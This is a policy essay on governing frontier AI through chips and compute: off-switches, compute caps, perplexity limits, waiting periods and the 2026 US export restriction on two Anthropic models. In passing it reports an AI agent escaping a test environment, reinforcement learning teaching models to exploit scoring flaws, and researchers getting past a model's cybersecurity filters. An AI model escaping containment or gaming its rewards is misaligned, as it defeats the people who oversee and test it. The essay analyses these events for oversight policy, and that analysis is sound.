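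Engineers seem to have fewer doubts about the idea than the industry's public statements suggest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, added that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but it fits with Nvidia's own products. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that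 lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to use it, which is the distinction Reber drew.

### Leverage over buyers

After the July summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Fear of backdoors can't explain all of that drop, because the US government had blocked H20 sales from April to July and China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips anyway. The security argument may have been partly a convenient justification, but the American proposals made it easy for China to use.

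A real off-switch would strengthen the argument considerably, because a government that can stop a chip for safety reasons can also stop it during a trade dispute. Suppose a country plans to spend $10 billion on chips and thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that the key holder will cut it off. Over five years, the chance is about 4.9 percent. If a cut-off would waste the whole purchase, the country should be willing to pay up to $490 million more for equivalent chips with no switch. At 5 percent a year, the five-year chance rises to about 23 percent and the maximum premium to $2.3 billion. These sums exclude the harm to hospitals, banks and others that rely on the chips.

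Buyers can act on such fears only if they can buy elsewhere. As long as Nvidia's chips are much better than the alternatives, many will accept conditions they dislike. The June text requires the Commerce Department to assess foreign competitors every year. The waiver is available only if enough foreign chips fall outside the requirement and other export powers haven't solved the problem. This makes commercial sense, but it means the checks are most likely to lapse when buyers can most easily avoid them.

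For AI safety, losing buyers matters more than losing revenue, because the off-switch can't stop chips that customers buy elsewhere. The governments most worried about American control would probably stop buying first, and a switch that covered only friendly countries would be of little use in an emergency elsewhere. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through hardware.

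Petrie's plan to split the power to sign licences, meant to guard against lost and stolen keys, could also reduce this problem if governments held the keys. Suppose the United States, China and a third country each hold one. If all three must sign, any one of them could stop every chip, and if only one must sign, each could keep its own chips running whatever the others wanted. If any two must sign, neither the United States nor China could stop the chips or keep them running alone.

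The drawback is that two governments would have to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous system, and one of them might deny that anything was wrong. The arrangement also depends on the third country being independent. Clipper's keys were also divided, but agencies of the same government would have held both halves, so the division gave foreign buyers no protection.

Even if the licence keys were divided well, Nvidia would still hold the key that signs its firmware, and Nvidia is subject to US law. A buyer who feared the US government would want proof that no firmware update could stop the chips, as well as a share of control over the off-switch. Until someone can provide that proof, shared keys are more likely to reassure governments that already have some trust in one another than to persuade China.

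## Ceilings on computing power and on capability

Governments that shared the keys to an off-switch would still have to agree on when to use them. Several proposals offer a compute cap as the rule. Officials can apply a cap without judging a system's goals or behavior, and before a dangerous system exists. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a cap that is strict today may be lenient in two years.

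### Three caps and a reporting threshold

Anthony Aguirre gives figures for a cap on computing power in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human. No AI output could use more than 10^27 operations, counting both training and running the system, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Governments could adjust both numbers later. Reaching the speed limit would take 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and at that rate they would use up the total allowance in 116 days.

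The speed limit addresses minds like Vinge's fast prisoner, but it is so high that a model that uses a trillion operations on each fragment of text could still produce 100 million fragments a second. The limit would matter mainly for huge numbers of copies working together, and only if the law counted connected copies as one system. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent a runaway superintelligence and thinks they are too blunt to stop every dangerous system below that level. Aguirre proposes strict legal liability and licences for those systems.

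The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Soares worked on corrigibility, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would take 19 months to reach Aguirre's cap and 14 hours to reach MIRI's.

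Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on how to enforce a cap. They call their system a "Compute Pause Button" and take most of its parts from earlier work at MIRI. They don't set a threshold, but they mention that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 operations. Some parts are technical, such as chips designed not to work in a large cluster. Others trace chips and their buyers, or limit how many chips manufacturers may produce and export. They compare a working system to taxation, in which a law defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and auditors look for cheating afterwards.

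| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 operations in total, 10^20 a second | A ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for further training | A ban |
| Pause button | Adjustable, perhaps 10^25 at first | Controls on chips and their supply block the training run |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for training | Legal duties for the developer |

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these rules in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no upper limit on compute, so a developer that meets these requirements may train much larger models.

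### What inspectors would need to see

The simplest check is to count chips. A site with 1,000 of the chips described above can perform at most 3.2 × 10^25 operations in a year. It would need more than 30 years to exceed Aguirre's cap, so inspectors enforcing that cap could ignore the site. The same site could exceed MIRI's cap in under 12 days, so inspectors enforcing a lower cap have to watch more sites.

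Inspectors of a large site have to know whether its chips trained one enormous model or answered questions for millions of customers. They can't learn this by counting alone, because a data centre with 100,000 chips performs 10^27 operations every four months either way. Aguirre proposes that developers report the compute behind every model above 10^25 operations, or above 10^18 operations a second. At first they would send good-faith estimates each quarter, along with the energy and money spent on the model's outputs. Later the hardware would attach a cryptographically signed total to every output. Meters and licences built into the chips could enforce the limit directly, if engineers can make them secure.

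The count has to cover a model's whole history. Otherwise a company could train a model up to the limit, save it, and start a "new" run from the saved copy. It could also spread one run over several sites, none large enough to attract attention.

Aguirre argues that all this would be minimally invasive, because only a few large companies make or operate the relevant hardware and the monitoring software could report totals without revealing anyone's data or models. That is plausible at 10^27 operations, but less so at MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, which would bring in many universities and small companies. The pause button would also require sellers and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Even the totals are sensitive, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance whatever guarantees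 a cap includes.

An inspection system would also start with gaps in its records, such as the roughly 140,000 chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled. If those chips were all in one place and as fast as the ones in these examples, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about eight days. A more realistic hidden project would have far fewer chips, but the number it needs depends on how efficiently it can train.

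### The same model for less compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from fewer operations, through better training methods, data or design. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient every year. If that rate continues, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will fall to about a sixth of its previous level each year. The table assumes 1,000 chips running at full speed and a home computer a tenth as fast as one of those chips.

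| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on one home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3.2 years | 32,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 months | 5,300 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 month | 880 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5 days | 147 years |
| 6 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 36 minutes | 8 months |

A model that takes ten times the permitted computing power to train today would fit under the cap in about 15 months. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level every year. After three years, Aguirre's cap would fall from 10^27 to 4.6 × 10^24, and MIRI's from 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^21. Sixteen chips could reach MIRI's reduced cap in just over three days, so the exemption for small clusters would have to shrink as well.

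The last row of the table is the least certain. A large model may not fit in a home computer's memory, and nobody knows whether training can keep getting six times as efficient each year for six years. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one design is 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Davidson thinks this matters little for whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but it matters more for a falling cap, because the gains that companies measure at the frontier may not carry over to a hobbyist's machine. If small runs became only three times as efficient each year, the fall in the last row would take nearly ten years instead of six, though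 faster chips would shorten that time.

Al Ramiah and colleagues anticipate the problem and would have an expert panel revise the threshold. The panel would use broad tests of ability and lower the cap when a new model matched the previous best with less compute. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. But if the panel met once a year, the cap would be up to six times too lenient by the next meeting. The panel would also learn about a more efficient method only after a developer had used it, and only if that developer told the truth.

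### Anthropic's disclosure

Figures that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 make the problem look more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

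A cap of 10^27 would have allowed all of those models. Even a reporting rule set at 10^26, the figure in California's SB 53, can miss some of the most capable systems. McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on such a threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If methods improve sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. After that, the lower threshold would miss as much as the 10^26 threshold does now.

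The disclosure alarmed some people who want an international agreement. In backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause couldn't last as long.

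Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" Claude models does not mean all. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then would reduce this to 10^26. By that estimate, a hidden project with 2,000 chips would still need about 19 months to make an equivalent model, and longer for Fable 5.2. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would exceed Aguirre's cap. These are an outsider's estimates, but they show that Kaplan's statement doesn't make caps useless. The models that go furthest beyond existing ones may still need the most computing power, and a cap could delay them, though it would do much less to keep existing abilities scarce.

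### From a falling cap to a ban on research

If a cap keeps falling, it eventually covers computers that people own for other purposes, such as gaming. Governments could limit these machines, which would mean monitoring private homes, or they could let the cap lapse. The remaining option is to slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach from the start by prohibiting research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

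The case for such a ban is that a training method needing only a sixth of the compute would weaken a cap as much as smuggling in six times the permitted chips. It would also be harder to control. Inspectors can find a data centre by its size and electricity use, but a published method can spread everywhere in a day and nobody can recall it. Scientists have accepted limits of this kind before. In 1940, physicists in the United States agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission, and American law still restricts information about nuclear weapon design.

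Opponents of restricting AI efficiency research have strong arguments. The research that makes a dangerous model cheaper also makes a hospital's software cheaper and reduces the electricity that AI consumes. An improvement in training may come from statistics, chip engineering or pure mathematics, whereas nuclear weapons design is a narrow field. Researchers who study how models work in order to make them safer may also discover ways to make them more efficient. A small experiment is enough to test many ideas, so enforcing a complete ban could require access to scientists' notes and conversations. In the United States, a ban on publishing would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment.

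A less intrusive option is to limit the compute that companies spend on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company's research compute fell by half and its labour, including work by AI, stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27 percent. A 90 percent cut would slow it by about 65 percent. Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, however many ideas they have. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, leaving less than half attributable to AI's own work, and that this favours regulating research compute. The exponents are uncertain, especially if AI becomes much better at choosing which experiments to run.

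Someone would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield observe that the most robust definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety work and for serving customers. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because companies would have an incentive to relabel such research as something else. They would deliberately exempt work that takes little compute, such as a scientist's work at a whiteboard. Restricting capabilities research this way would slow progress without stopping it, so a cap would still have to be lowered, though more gradually.

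A limit on large experiments seems much easier to defend than a ban on ideas, because inspectors can check it with the same records they would need for a compute cap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, with outside evaluators working at each company to verify the figures. Supporters of MIRI's treaty can reply that a limit on large experiments may be too weak once AI systems do most of the research, since small efficiency gains add up when thousands of systems are looking for them around the clock.

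### Perplexity as a speed gauge

Since compute is only a proxy for ability, another approach is to limit ability itself. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the plan's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company that wanted to exceed a limit would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

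Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gives the correct fragment a probability of one half, then one quarter, then one eighth. The geometric mean, a type of average, is one quarter, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely fragments. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

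OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent. Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The first limit would be a loss that companies agreed not to go below until they could monitor their models well enough.

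A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap, which is that regulators don't have to keep adjusting it for efficiency. If a better method produces a stronger pretrained model from the same compute, the loss falls and the company gets closer to the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who welcomed OpenAI's publication of the measure. One thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because a large part of recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

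Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well and doesn't affect the pretraining loss.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but Kaplan's post lists them at 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in their pretraining scores. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The efficiency problem has returned in another form, because companies can get more ability from the same pretrained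 model.

The incentive to use more reinforcement learning may be worse than the gap in measurement. Kaplan warns that such training "may be a more dangerous path". Predicting text gives a model broad knowledge, while reinforcement learning trains it to score well on tasks and can also teach it to exploit flaws in the scoring. A rule that made companies rely more on reinforcement learning could slow capability growth but still leave systems harder to trust.

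A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could leave code out of pretraining, score badly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. The score also depends on the length of the fragments into which a model divides text. If one model divides a text into 1,000 fragments and has an average loss of 1.0, an equally good predictor that divides it into 800 longer fragments has an average loss of 1.25. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so nobody can compare their published figures. A shared test would solve that only if no company trained on it or deliberately avoided training on similar material.

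OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would help prevent gaming as well as check compliance. A broader set of tests wouldn't be simple either, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Perplexity looks useful as one of several warning signs, particularly for comparing successive models from one company, but the case of o1 is a good reason not to make it the only limit.

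### A waiting period for the next generation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to control how quickly one generation of AI builds the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for the overall pace. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks a halt is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead.

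The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that Amodei suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, until people can no longer check one generation before another replaces it. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems before the model helped develop its successor.

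Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

Critics who want a complete halt find this almost worthless. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85. Häggström optimistically assumes that it will take six more generations to reach a critical level of ability, in which case waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations.

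The actual delay would probably be shorter, because older models could keep doing research during each wait. Companies might also use the waits for work that doesn't need the new model, such as building data centres. The wait helps only if evaluators can find serious faults in that time and the government is willing to act on them. Still, a fixed number of days is easier to verify than a system's intelligence. Inspectors would mainly need to know when training ended and whether anyone used the model for research before the wait ended. They would also have to watch for indirect use, such as training an older model on the new one's answers.

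### Delay, cheating and self-interest

The most direct drawback of any ceiling is that useful things arrive later. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and both essays stress AI's potential in medicine. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year, a single 75-day delay would lead to about 205,000 deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 39,000, given 8 billion people alive. A ten-year halt would lead to ten million deaths and would need to reduce the risk by 1 in 800.

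Those calculations support short delays if the risk is substantial and the time is used well, but not delays that reduce no risk. They leave out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and the possibility that a less safe rival reaches the same capabilities first, which could reverse it. A ceiling doesn't take away the models people already have, so the only loss is what stronger ones would have added.

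The advantage to rivals is harder to dismiss. At the current rate, a developer that improves its methods for a year while others stand still gains as much as it would from six times the compute. OpenAI has complained of a milder disadvantage. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It therefore wants common limits, so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

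Common limits help only if they include everyone close to the frontier. Aguirre accepts that China and the United States would each first have to decide, for their own reasons, against building superintelligence, and would then need strong verification to trust one another. Amodei would pursue coordination with China but keep the export controls, so that the United States loses less of its lead by slowing down. That plan has some tension, because China has little reason to accept a slower pace that is meant to leave it behind. A cheat with one thirty-sixth of the compute used for today's best model could also match it after about two years of sixfold annual progress in methods, provided it had access to them. An agreement could therefore work for a few years, but not indefinitely.

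David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own benefit, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. The suspicion has some basis. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulation but also objects to letting Amodei set the terms. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

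How well the charge fits depends on the measure. Expensive licences protect established companies, but a fixed ceiling on ability lets followers catch up while the leader waits. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier also burdens the leader most. Thresholds can exempt small developers, at least until efficiency gains bring dangerous abilities within their reach. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models in the range that the lower threshold would newly cover. These burdens on leading companies weaken the charge but don't disprove it, since a company can accept some burdens in order to influence the rest. The charge supports having independent officials write the rules more than it supports having no rules.

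Sacks would rely on the companies and the courts. In September he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He prefers product liability to a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Aguirre also wants stricter liability, partly because lawmakers could introduce it quickly while they wrote other rules, but he does not think it can prevent the largest disasters. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a court can't collect more than the company has.

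## The 2026 restriction of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Sacks had not always wanted to leave AI safety to companies and courts. In June 2026 he defended the US Commerce Department for using export controls to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the restriction as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

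### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5 has strong filters against misuse for hacking, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave access only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

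The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official says the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also says the company never refused to fix a problem.

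At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, wherever that person was. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

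The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a check that caught 99 percent of foreign users would let a million through if 100 million tried. Anthropic therefore chose the worldwide shutdown, but the threat of prosecution left it few other options.

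Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

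| Period | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | Approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | The general public, with a stricter filter | Approved organisations, with more to follow |

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

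### How an export rule stopped a service at home

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, but US rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats the release as an export to France. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. An online service in the United States has many users who are neither, and it usually doesn't know who they are, so it has to block everyone to comply with a ban on foreign users.

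The department could act without warning because it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. This letter covered every foreign national. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

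Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had previously used that regulation to restrict users in every country.

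The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question to a server and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department issued opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

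Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one reply the department might make, that distillation could carry much of a model's ability abroad without moving any weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they could help someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them.

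Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case after access returned. The lawsuit therefore didn't settle whether the department had the power it used.

### What users lost

Customers kept access to Anthropic's older models throughout. Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic seems to have decided case by case who could keep using it. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* describes a pattern in which US security firms had access and a European agency did not.

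Few businesses depended on Fable 5 when it was suspended, three days after its launch. Forrester's *Total Recall* considered substantial harm to large companies unlikely, but warned that the next suspension might not come so soon after a launch. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion, the plaintiff, claimed every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Legion could have used the model for only three days.

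The most careful measurement is in Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Programmers who use Anthropic's coding tool often leave a line in their public work that names the model. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged, or accepted into the program, within seven days.

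Losing Fable 5 made little difference to the merge rate. The model's share of the first group's labelled requests fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent, and most of the work moved to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69 percent on a coding benchmark where Fable 5 scored 80. Relative to the comparison group, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Developers in the first group opened about 5.0 requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 existed. After the model came back, only 27 percent of their labelled requests named it, perhaps partly because many subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits after July 7.

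However, these developers were already getting about 93 percent of their requests merged before Fable 5's release, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only about 7 points. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers who wrote the requests had merged 95 percent of them, which shows that they were satisfied with the code but not that it was good. Hua also couldn't measure time saved. The results are decent evidence that programmers can give up a new model with little loss when a slightly weaker one is available in the same tool. A company that had built its products on one model for a year, or that lost all of a developer's models at once, could fare much worse.

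Security specialists were more worried. Nearly 150 signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, opposing the order (as reported in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software, but only the defenders can be expected to obey a restriction. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one critic warned that a blunt restriction could "slow patching" and "fracture teams". These warnings are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a record of attacks that succeeded because defenders had lost the models.

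One drawback remained after the suspension ended. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the episode undercut the government's programme to promote American AI abroad. Chinese regulators had raised a similar fear about Nvidia's chips, but could cite only proposals.

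### Whether the order was justified

Much of the case for acting rests on Anthropic's own description of its models. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger filters, so a large enough hole in the filters would give the public something close to Mythos 5. Officials who believed they had found such a hole had good reason to act before they were certain, because they could reverse a mistaken suspension but not a successful cyberattack. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated the flaw and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

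The strength of that case depends on how much the workaround exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the workaround exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. It reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also thought they concerned defensive work.

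The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted its product back on sale. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to know whether officials had found something worse.

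Even if the flaw was serious, the order addressed it poorly. An American criminal could have exploited it, and a foreign spy could have used an American's account. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the department took two weeks to exempt them.

The order also singled out a company that was already fighting the administration. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but doesn't prove it. Later in June, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners, but at officials' request rather than under an order.

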